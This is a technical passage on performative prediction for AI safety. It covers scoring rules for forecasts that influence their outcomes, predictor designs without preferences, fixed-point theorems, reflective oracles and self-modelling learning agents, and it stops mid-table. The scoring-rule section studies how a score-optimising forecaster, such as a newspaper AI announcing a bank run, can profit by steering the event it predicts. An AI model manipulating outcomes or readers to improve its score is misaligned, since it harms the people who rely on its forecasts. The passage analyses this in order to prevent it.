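A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters so that they get the highest expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Squared error is a standard example, with a lower error counting as a better score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a 2025 paper on such rules, traces an important assumption to John McCarthy, who stated explicitly in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event.

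Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters who can influence the outcome they predict. They assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function and the person setting the reward doesn't. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a reaction function with exactly one correct forecast under which an incorrect forecast gets a better expected score. They also show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution that meets mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never correct unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

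We can see the reason by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

$$g(p)\bigl(1 - g(p)\bigr) \;+\; \bigl(p - g(p)\bigr)^2.$$

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. At a correct forecast the second part is 0, and a small move away from it adds only the square of a small number. The first part usually changes in proportion to the move, so a small inaccuracy that makes the event more predictable lowers the expected error. In the first overflow case, the expected error is lowest at a forecast of 0.425, at which the true probability is 0.3875. The expected error there is 0.23875, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast.

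An error of less than 4 percentage points may be tolerable, but the incentive can also favour a harmful outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts a bank run, with

$$g(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under this formula, the expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and its lowest value for any forecast below 0.5 is about 0.078. But announcing a run with certainty raises its true probability to 0.946 and lowers the expected error to 0.054. A system designed only to optimize its score would therefore announce a bank run with certainty, even though its objective doesn't include whether the bank survives.

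The example of the firms and the tank shows how arbitrary such a preference can be. Of the two correct forecasts, 0.05 has an expected squared error of 0.0475 and 0.9 has one of 0.09, so the reward favours the safe forecast. If the rush raised the probability of overflow to 0.97 instead of 0.9, a forecast of 0.97 would have an expected squared error of 0.029, and the reward would favour the forecast that makes an overflow likely.

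Better scoring rules help only partly. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as desired, provided the slope of the reaction function has a known limit. These rules penalise mistakes very unevenly. With a slope of at most 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01 by their measure, a mistake near a probability of 2/3 is penalised roughly 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. The researchers prove that every rule with this accuracy has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if only a limit on the slope is known. Where several forecasts are correct, the two-outcome rules still favour one of them.

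*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result for a narrower model of two-outcome forecasts that includes audits. In that model, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate the event. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the analysis covers only particular forms of reaction function.

In their simulations, the researchers drew random linear reaction functions for events with five outcomes and obtained 948 usable results. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. This is a toy setting, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts influence their targets, but the error also occurs outside hand-picked examples.

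Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to train forecasters towards stability by holding the observed outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. The forecaster then has no incentive to choose one correct forecast over another, and which one it reaches depends on accidents such as where training started. This removes a motive for manipulation, but in the example of the firms sharing the pipe, an accident can still lead to the forecast of 0.9.

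### Forecasting as if nobody will read the forecast

Another remedy is to ask for the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier safety work on "oracles", AI systems that only make predictions, took this approach. To train such a system, engineers can withhold a random fraction of its forecasts and score only those. Because nobody reads the scored forecasts, the system cannot raise its score by influencing readers.

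In the first overflow case, such a forecaster announces 0.6, the probability without a warning. The true probability falls to 0.3 when people react, but readers who understand that 0.6 assumes no warning haven't been misled. "The tank will probably overflow unless someone acts" is often the most useful kind of warning. With the firms sharing the pipe, the forecaster announces 0.05 if there would be no rush without an announcement, and this forecast is correct and safe.

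Training leaves people without a warning on the days when the forecast is withheld. If the engineers withhold one forecast in a hundred, the probability of overflow on those days is 0.6 instead of 0.3. They could withhold forecasts only in a simulator, but the training would then depend on how well the simulator matches reality.

The approach does badly when the policy reads its own certificate. The valve program's probability of overflow is 0.001 if nobody publishes a forecast, but rises to 0.03 once the program reads the 0.001 figure. The forecast is correct for the case where nothing is published, but it understates the actual risk by a factor of 30. It would be useful only if the engineers could keep it from the program.

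### A predictor without preferences

LawZero, an AI safety organisation, proposes to build a predictor that models such reactions but has no preference about them. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the design. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator gives probabilities and decides whether to approve the generator's proposals. Only the estimator has to be neutral, much as a proof checker has to be reliable even if the program that finds the proofs isn't.

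The training has to satisfy consequence invariance, which means that neither the finished estimator nor any update to it may depend on how much anyone values the downstream effects of its predictions. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a system according to the effects of its outputs, and training for anticipated future performance. The estimator learns only to answer the present question accurately from the data at hand.

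Fornasiere and colleagues recognise that accurate prediction brings the incentive back if the answer influences the event. Their solution is to ask what the probability of the event would be if the estimator were to output $q$, which is $g(q)$ in the terms used above, for various values of $q$. The estimator doesn't choose which $q$ to announce, so it can't improve its score by picking one that makes the event predictable. For the firms and the tank, accurate answers would be 0.05 for every $q$ below 0.5 and 0.9 for the rest. Asking about several values of $q$ is much more informative than asking for a single forecast, and it would also reveal that the operator with the spare drain makes every exact forecast wrong.

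It is hard to get accurate answers about values that nobody has announced, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open problem. If the control room has always announced 0.05, its records contain nothing about how the firms would respond to 0.9. A good causal model might predict their response, but an error in that prediction would be hard to detect without announcing 0.9 and risking a flood.

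If several predictions are consistent, someone must still choose which to announce. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by taking the prediction "which commits the least about the future". If that means the probability closest to one half, the rule selects 0.9 over 0.05 and the tank probably overflows. The selection rule would then cause the flood, even though the estimator has no goal of flooding the tank. For a safety forecast, it would be better to let people see the consistent predictions and choose 0.05 because it keeps the tank safe, although someone who wanted a flood could use the same predictions to choose 0.9.

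It is also too early to say whether training can produce such an estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have coherent goals, and that training without information about consequences does not favour acquiring them. This argument is plausible but not a proof. They describe the work as under way, and they have yet to test each component at larger scales.

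## Fixed-point theorems that guarantee a consistent self-model

Choosing among consistent predictions requires that at least one exists. The 1954 argument shows that one does when the prediction is a single probability and the reaction function is continuous. But a model that contains the policy usually has to predict more than one number, such as the valve setting at every level. Let $F$ be the map that takes a proposed self-model $x$ and returns what would happen, according to the world model, if the system and the people around it acted on $x$. The self-model is consistent if $F(x) = x$. Four theorems give conditions under which such an $x$ exists, and each suits a different kind of self-model.

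### Brouwer's theorem for lists of probabilities

Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous map from a non-empty, convex and compact set in $n$-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point (*Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, 2025). A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary.

Lists of $n$ probabilities form such a set. Suppose the control room publishes overflow forecasts for 20 tanks, and the operators' response to any one forecast can affect all the tanks. If the 20 true probabilities vary continuously with the 20 published ones, at least one list of forecasts would be correct if published.

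The conditions on the set matter too. Turning a ring by a quarter circle is continuous but moves every point, which is possible because a ring isn't convex. Halving a probability leaves only 0 unchanged, so a forecaster who never announces 0 has no fixed point.

### Kakutani's theorem for randomised choices

Kakutani's theorem lets $F$ return a set of permitted outcomes instead of a single one. The domain is again non-empty, convex and compact, and each set of outcomes must be non-empty and convex. The map must also have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of inputs and permitted outcomes converges, the limiting outcome is permitted at the limiting input. Then some $x$ belongs to $F(x)$. The theorem suits policies that randomise, because a policy indifferent between two actions may take any mixture of them, and those mixtures form a convex set.

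The theorem repairs the case of the operator with the spare drain, where the probability of overflow drops from 0.6 to 0.05 at a forecast of 0.3. Now suppose that a forecast of exactly 0.3 may trigger either response. The permitted probabilities at 0.3 then fill the whole interval from 0.05 to 0.6, and one of them is 0.3:

$$\tfrac{5}{11} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{6}{11} \times 0.05 = 0.3.$$

If the operator leaves the drain shut on 5 days in 11, chosen at random, the forecast of 0.3 is correct every day. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the operator will do this. An operator who always opens the drain when the forecast is 0.3 makes the forecast wrong but keeps the probability of overflow at 0.05. Randomising here makes the forecast consistent by raising that probability sixfold, to 0.3.

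### The Knaster–Tarski theorem for sets of allowed behaviours

The Knaster–Tarski theorem relies on order instead of continuity. Every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point, as *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) explains. A map is monotone if a larger input always gives an output at least as large. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 or the subsets of a given set, ordered by inclusion.

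Verifiers can use this theorem to define which behaviours are allowed. For example, the slow valve can open by only 1 unit per step but can shut at once, and we assume outflows are whole numbers. A state consists of the level and the current outflow. A state is allowed if its level is at most 10 and the controller can choose a next outflow after which every possible next state is also allowed. This definition refers to itself, so we write $F(K)$ for the set of states that would be allowed if $K$ were the set of allowed states. Adding states to $K$ never removes any from $F(K)$, so the theorem applies.

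To find the greatest fixed point, we start with every state at or below level 10 and apply $F$. The first round removes the states above level 9 with the valve shut, because the valve can open only to 1 and an inflow of 2 could then cause a spill. The second round removes nothing, and the earlier shield keeps the tank in exactly the states that remain.

The empty set is also a fixed point, because if no state is allowed, no choice leads only to allowed states. A proof that some consistent set exists is therefore of no use here, and the verifier needs the greatest fixed point. For the set of states the system can reach, the exact answer is instead the least fixed point, and any larger one is a sound but coarser summary.

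The theorem also covers the firms that hurry to use the pipe, because their reaction function jumps upwards and is therefore monotone. The two correct forecasts, 0.05 and 0.9, are the function's least and greatest fixed points. The drain operator's reaction jumps downwards and the diagonal policy reverses the verdict it receives, so neither is monotone.

### Banach's theorem for discounted values

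Banach's theorem has the strongest condition and the strongest conclusion. If a map from a complete space (one without missing limit points) to itself multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some $c < 1$, it has exactly one fixed point. Repeatedly applying the map from any starting point gives a sequence that converges to this fixed point, and each application multiplies the remaining distance by at most $c$.

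Suppose a controller estimates the total future cost $V(x)$ of following its own policy from state $x$, counting each later step at $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. The estimate has to satisfy

$$V(x) = \text{cost}(x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(x')],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Changing $V$ by at most $s$ everywhere changes the right-hand side by at most $\gamma s$, so the map is a contraction when $\gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs between 0 and 1 per step, an initial estimate of 0 is wrong by at most 10, and after 100 rounds the error is below 0.0003.

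The fixed point is unique, so nobody has to choose between several. But a spill 100 steps away counts for only $0.9^{100}$, or about one part in 38,000, of a spill now, so the discounted cost can be low even when a spill is certain to happen later. The contraction can also fail if the world responds to $V$, for example if upstream operators read the controller's cost estimates and adjust the inflow.

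### An oracle for programs that use the same oracle

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies Kakutani's theorem to programs that predict one another. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. Plain simulation never finishes when programs simulate each other, and a halting oracle, which reports whether an ordinary program stops, can't in general predict programs that also use a halting oracle.

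A query is a pair $(M, p)$. Here $M$ is a program that may flip coins and call the oracle $O$, and that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. The number $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Roughly, the query is whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle has to satisfy

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0,$$

with certainty in both cases. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer at random, with any probabilities. Repeated calls are independent, so a program that makes the same query twice may get two different answers.

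The program $M = 1 - O(M, \tfrac12)$ queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite. If it returned 1 with a probability above one half, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always return 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half fails in the same way. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it answers 1 half the time.

The drain operator also fits this pattern. Let $M$ simulate the day, including an operator who opens the drain if $O(M, 0.3) = 1$, and return 1 if the tank overflows. The oracle must then answer 1 with probability $6/11$, which makes the probability of overflow 0.3. A consistent answer still exists if the operator queries the oracle three times and opens the drain only after three answers of 1. The oracle then answers 1 to each query with probability 0.817, because $0.817^3$ is about $6/11$, and the probability of overflow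 is still 0.3.

### How the existence proof works

Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program returns 1. A program here includes the contents of its memory, so after one step of computation it counts as a different program with its own entry.

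The map $F$ takes a pair of tables and returns every pair that follows from it by these rules:

- The oracle's entry for $(M,p)$ is 1 if the old entry for $M$ is above $p$, 0 if it is below $p$, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals $p$.
- A program's entry comes from its first step. If it has halted, the entry is its output. After an ordinary step, it is the old entry of the program that results. For a coin flip or an oracle call, it is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

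Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and the pairs of tables form a convex, compact set. Because $F$ allows a free choice at equality, each set of outcomes is convex and $F$ has a closed graph. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions then guarantees a fixed point, which is a pair of tables that $F$ permits as its own outcome. Induction on running time shows that if a program halts with probability 1, its entry in this pair is the true probability that it returns 1.

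If the programs make only a limited number of queries from a finite list, a more elementary proof turns the queries into a game. For $n$ queries and at most $B$ calls per program, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players with two options each. The operator who makes one query three times needs seven players. One player's probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. Three players copy that probability to provide independent answers, and the other three have payoffs that keep the copies accurate. Any Nash equilibrium of the game, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone, yields suitable answers.

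### Why this does not contradict the diagonal argument

The diagonal argument needs an operation that changes every possible answer. Swapping "yes" and "no" does this, but replacing a probability $p$ with $1-p$ leaves one half unchanged. A program could still create a contradiction if it could learn the oracle's exact probability of answering 1 and respond with certainty, but the oracle gives it only random samples. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that randomising at equality stops programs from determining the probability exactly.

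No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. If one were, a second program could analyse the oracle's code, calculate to within one quarter the probability that the oracle answers 1 about the second program, and then return the oracle's less likely answer with certainty. The theorem that no algorithm is right about every policy therefore still holds. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online essay, describes a computable variant that is accurate only about programs that run for a short enough time.

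Sam Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, shows how close the construction comes to a contradiction. No ordinary always-halting program can imitate every always-halting program, because changing its outputs on the diagonal gives another always-halting program that it doesn't imitate. With a reflective oracle, a single always-halting program can reproduce the output probabilities of every always-halting program that uses the oracle and returns 0 or 1.

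Suppose the diagonal policy queries $O(M, 0.01)$ before its first step, where $M$ simulates the policy for six steps at the maximum inflow and returns 1 if the tank spills. An answer of 0 means that the probability of a spill is at most 0.01, and the policy then shuts the valve for good. After an answer of 1, the policy follows the careful rule. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 0 in 1 percent of runs, which makes the probability of a spill exactly 0.01. The answer 0 is therefore true, yet the tank spills every time the policy receives it. If the policy queries $O(M, 0)$ instead, the oracle always answers 1, so the policy stays careful and the tank never spills. This matches the sound verifier that never certifies the diagonal policy.

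### Several consistent answers, some of them unsafe

Suppose the specification for the tank that the hurrying firms use limits the probability of overflow to 0.1. An engineer proves that a correct forecast exists and checks that a forecast of 0.05 is correct and within the limit. This shows that one consistent state is safe, but the system may be in the other, where the forecast and the probability of overflow are both 0.9.

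A valid guarantee can cover every fixed point. When the reaction function is monotone and higher values are worse, checking the greatest fixed point is enough, and here that check fails. Alternatively, the guarantee can include a reason why the system will be at 0.05. For instance, the control room's software might start from 0 and apply the reaction function until the forecast stops changing, which gives 0.05. The engineer then also has to prove that the software works and that the firms act on its forecast rather than a rumour.

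Reflective oracles have the same problem. Fallenstein and colleagues define an agent that compares two actions with a single query. The agent uses a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected utilities of the two actions, and its action is the answer to $O(E, \tfrac12)$. They prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

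For example, two such agents might each control one valve on a tank at level 10. The inflow is 2 and each valve can release 1, so the tank spills unless both open. Each agent values a safe tank at 0.8 and keeping its own valve shut, which saves water, at 0.2. If the other valve opens with probability $r$, opening has expected value $0.8r$ and staying shut has value 0.2, so $E$ returns 1 with probability $0.4 + 0.4r$. Three outcomes are consistent: both valves open and the tank doesn't spill, both stay shut and it does, or each opens with probability 1/4 and it spills with probability 15/16. The existence theorem gives no reason to expect the first outcome over the other two.

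Giving no value to saved water wouldn't remove the bad outcome. If each agent expects the other valve to stay shut, opening and staying shut would both be worth 0, so the oracle could still select "shut". A contract that makes each valve open at level 7 or above, whatever the other does, leaves only the safe outcome because the action no longer depends on the prediction.

### The cost of finding a fixed point

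For one forecast and a continuous reaction function, halving the interval 20 times locates a fixed point to within a millionth, although it may miss others. Finding a fixed point for many forecasts at once is much harder. Testing every combination of 11 values for each of 20 tanks would take $11^{20}$, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$, evaluations. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* reports that, in many settings where an algorithm can only evaluate the function, general-purpose methods are not qualitatively better than such a search. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, even for a fixed, coarse accuracy and a function of limited steepness, every algorithm that can only evaluate the function needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with $n$.

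Even with access to the function's code, finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either. Exact fixed points can be impossible to compute. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) describes computable functions on a square that have fixed points, but none whose coordinates a program can calculate to arbitrary precision.

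A point that $F$ barely moves may be far from any fixed point. If the true probability is always 0.001 above the forecast, up to a maximum of 1, then a forecast of 0.05 is almost correct, but the only exactly correct forecast is 1. A forecaster who starts at 0.05 and corrects the error once a day will reach 1 after 950 days. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) treats finding a point close to a true fixed point as a separate task, called strong approximation.

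Fixed points are easier to find in practice when reactions are monotone. With forecasts to three decimal places, starting all 20 at 0 and applying $F$ repeatedly reaches the least fixed point in at most 20,000 rounds. But this bound grows exponentially with the number of decimal places, and *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* shows that computing the least or greatest fixed point is NP-hard in general, even for a single number. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) reports that, if those assumptions hold, even the easier task of finding any fixed point of a monotone map has no polynomial-time algorithm.

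A safety guarantee may depend on more than one fixed point, which further increases the computation required. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that, for polynomial maps, deciding whether a fixed point lies within a given distance of a given point is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Ruling out unsafe fixed points in a region is a similar problem, though it takes only polynomial time when the number of forecasts is fixed. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (2020) shows that proving a fixed point is unique is also hard, even for monotone maps.

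Specifying a selection rule can also make the computation harder. Some algorithms find a Nash equilibrium by following a specified path from an easy starting point. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) notes that computing the equilibrium at the end of such a path is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that this is harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

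### Consistent but false

All four theorems are about the map $F$, which someone has to write down. If the model assumes that the valve opens on command but the real valve has jammed, "the program will open the valve and the level will fall" is still a consistent self-model. Only a measurement of the valve or the water would reveal the error.

A reflective oracle can be consistent and still be misleading about the program it describes. Suppose a program searches for a proof that a policy is safe, returns 1 if it finds one, and otherwise never halts. Fallenstein and colleagues extend their definition to such programs, and Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle then redistributes the probability of not halting among the possible outputs. The oracle may therefore answer as if the search had certainly returned 1, even if no proof exists. Engineers can prevent this by adding a time limit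 after which the program returns 0.

The agents also have to share one oracle. Suppose two valve agents use different oracles, each consistent, with both valves opening under one and both staying shut under the other. Then only one valve opens, and the tank spills. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a common oracle for separate players, but consider it sensible when one agent predicts both itself and its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for such agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but without ever establishing how close its current answer is.

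## Agents that learn a model containing themselves

The fixed-point theorems assume a given map, whereas a learning agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its world. As in Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm, the true hypothesis has to be on the list. If the world contains the agent, that hypothesis has to describe the agent's own learning, which itself depends on the list.

### A grain of truth

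Suppose a valve controller considers a list of theories $\nu$ about its surroundings and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$. It predicts with the mixture

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu.$$

If the true theory $\mu$ is on the list, $\xi$ gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that, with probability 1, the controller's predictions about the whole future converge to the correct ones. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the world needn't be stationary, so $\mu$ can include other agents that are also learning.

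The total error is also bounded. The error at each step is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for predicting with $\xi$ when $\mu$ is true. The expected sum of these errors over all time is at most $-\ln w(\mu)$, or about 6.9 for a prior weight of one in a thousand. A step at which some event's probability is wrong by 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.02, so the expected number of such steps is at most 345. The bound doesn't determine when they occur, so one could happen on the day of a flood.

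Kalai and Lehrer (1993) applied this kind of learning to repeated games in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They showed that if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, the players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

The condition is hard to meet when every player is a learner. Suppose two controllers each hold a list of strategies that the other might follow. The first controller's best strategy depends on its own list and may not be on the second's. Adding it to the second's list changes what the second controller expects, and so changes that controller's best strategy, which may now be missing from the first's list. Adding that one starts the process again. The two lists therefore have to form a fixed point, in which each list already contains the other controller's best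 strategy.

Wyeth and colleagues cite a small example from Kalai and Lehrer, a list of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round $t$ or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's $t$, some strategy on the list is a best response. But the list is suitable only for a single, known game. The set of all strategies would contain every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

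Results by John Nachbar made a general solution look unlikely. For a broad class of repeated games, he showed that no set of strategies meets four conditions together:

- players learn to predict one another;
- simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, don't lead outside the set;
- every player has a nearly best response in the set;
- for every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.

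The solution that researchers eventually found gives up the last condition.

### From AIXI to worlds that contain other learners

AIXI is an ideal agent that sits outside its world. Its list of possible environments includes every one whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with more weight on the simpler ones. A world that contains a second AIXI is too hard to compute to be on the list, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply there.

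In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein replaced this list with all programs that can query a shared reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument, which has three main steps. First, a program with the oracle can compute the probabilities of the world one player faces, which consists of the game and the other players' strategies. Second, such a program can also compute a best response by using the oracle to compare actions. Third, one program on the list gives every other program's behaviour at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The proof constructs this program with the recursion theorem, which lets it use its own text to look up the probabilities it has already assigned. A player can use this program as a prior, and the best response to that prior is again on the list.

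For a known, infinitely repeated game, Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with this prior almost surely come to behave approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. They say the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove this result. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time without being instructed to randomise.

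The second theorem covers every computable game with several players, even if the players don't know the rules or how many opponents they have. It shows that there are strategies, based on Thompson sampling, for which the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. A player using Thompson sampling picks one theory at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. An ordinary Bayesian player may never learn enough, because exploration may be too dangerous according to its beliefs.

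For a safety-critical controller, that fear may be justified. If Thompson sampling picks a theory in which the inflow never exceeds 1, the controller may shut the valve at level 9, and an actual inflow of 2 would then cause a spill. The theorem still holds, since one spill doesn't affect what happens in the limit. Convergence to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety either. For the two valves that must both open to prevent a spill, leaving both shut was also an equilibrium.

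The strategies in the second theorem are limit-computable. A function $f$ is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses $\phi(x,1), \phi(x,2), \dots$ that converges to $f(x)$, with no indication of how close the current guess is. For example, to find out whether a program ever halts, we can run it and guess "no" unless it stops, then change the guess to "yes". The guess will eventually be right and stay right, but while it is "no" we can't tell whether it is final. A function is estimable, a stronger condition, if a program can compute it to any requested accuracy. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as limit-computable, but according to Meulemans and colleagues this is true only of a version that may fall short of the optimum by some $\varepsilon$. An engineer who runs one of the theorem's strategies has to act on a guess for which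 the theorem gives no error bound.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans every future action in advance, so it has no need to predict itself. Catt and colleagues introduced an alternative in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy and learns about it from experience. It keeps one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture $\zeta$ over policies. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, a policy gains weight in $\zeta$ when it accurately predicts what the agent does. Self-AIXI then takes the action

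$$\arg\max_a\; Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if it takes $a$ after the history $h$ and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice is a small improvement on its predicted behaviour. Because its history consists of such improvements, $\zeta$ can learn to predict further ones, and the agent may gradually approach full planning without ever searching through plans.

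The tank shows what can go wrong. Suppose that levels are whole numbers, that shutting the valve at level 8 saves water worth 1 unit, and that a spill costs 100. At the maximum inflow the level then reaches 10, and the tank spills unless the controller opens the valve in the next step. If the controller believes it will do so with probability $p$, the value of shutting the valve is

$$1 - 100(1 - p),$$

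which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 0.99. A new controller that puts $p$ at 0.6 will therefore open the valve. But if it always opens the valve fully from level 8 upwards, the tank never gets above 9. It never observes what it does at level 10, so its belief about its behaviour there remains a guess.

Catt and colleagues assumed that such guesses are reasonable. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. Catt and colleagues also assumed, without constructing an example, that Self-AIXI's actual policy is one of those in $\zeta$. Wyeth and colleagues construct an example in which the policies and environments share one reflective oracle, so Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class and $\zeta$ gives it positive weight. The agent's beliefs about its own policy are then consistent, because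 they allow for the policy that results from holding them.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the assumption about guesses by making the agent explore. With a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random, and otherwise it acts as before. They prove that a Self-AIXI of this kind eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, given a grain of truth. For a related agent of their own, they state how small $\tau$ must be:

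$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this allows one random action in a thousand. A valve controller that decides once a minute would still act at random more than once a day, for ever. It would need a gate like the one that keeps the tank at or below 10, and the gate would then provide the safety guarantee.

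Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no world model and instead directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. This prediction is still self-referential, because future reward depends on the agent's later actions, and so the correct prediction depends on the predictor. AIQI therefore also needs a grain of truth, which Kim and Lee again obtain from a reflective oracle.

### One model for the agent and its world

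Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. A single model could instead predict both the agent's actions and the world. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an account of AIXI, suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables, and Meulemans and colleagues later developed the idea in detail.

Their embedded Bayesian agents consider "universes". A universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to whole histories of actions and observations, and so describes the agent along with everything else. The agent's mixture $\rho$ over universes contains a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, where $e$ is the next observation. After each step, the agent updates on both its own action and its observation. The mixture must give every history a positive probability so that $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ is always defined.

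The main prediction theorem is that if $\rho$ gives the true universe's histories at least a fixed fraction of their true probability, its predictions converge to the correct ones with probability 1. This covers predictions of both the agent's own actions and other agents' actions. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the condition by using reflective oracles and a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

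The true universe here depends on the agent's design. Meulemans and colleagues note that changing the prior changes the agent's policy, which changes the universe the agent is trying to learn. An engineer who adjusts the prior to correct a bad prediction therefore has to check again whether the new prior contains the new true universe.

Their solution concept is the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is related to that of other agents. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate equilibria of this kind in repeated games. Under further conditions, the agents also converge to an embedded equilibrium, which is defined by how the agents' behaviour is actually related rather than by what each agent believes about that relationship.

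The word "subjective" matters because the convergence theorem covers only what happens in the actual history. Suppose an agent always cooperates because it expects its partner to copy its moves, but the partner would cooperate regardless. The agent correctly predicts every move its partner makes, but because it never defects, it never finds out that it was wrong about how its partner would respond to defection.

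### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against a copy of itself. Both receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. Let $c$ be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and $d$ the same probability given that the agent defects. Cooperating is then worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $1 + 2d$, so the agent should cooperate if

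$$c - d > \tfrac12.$$

For instance, suppose the agent considers four universes, with these probabilities:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

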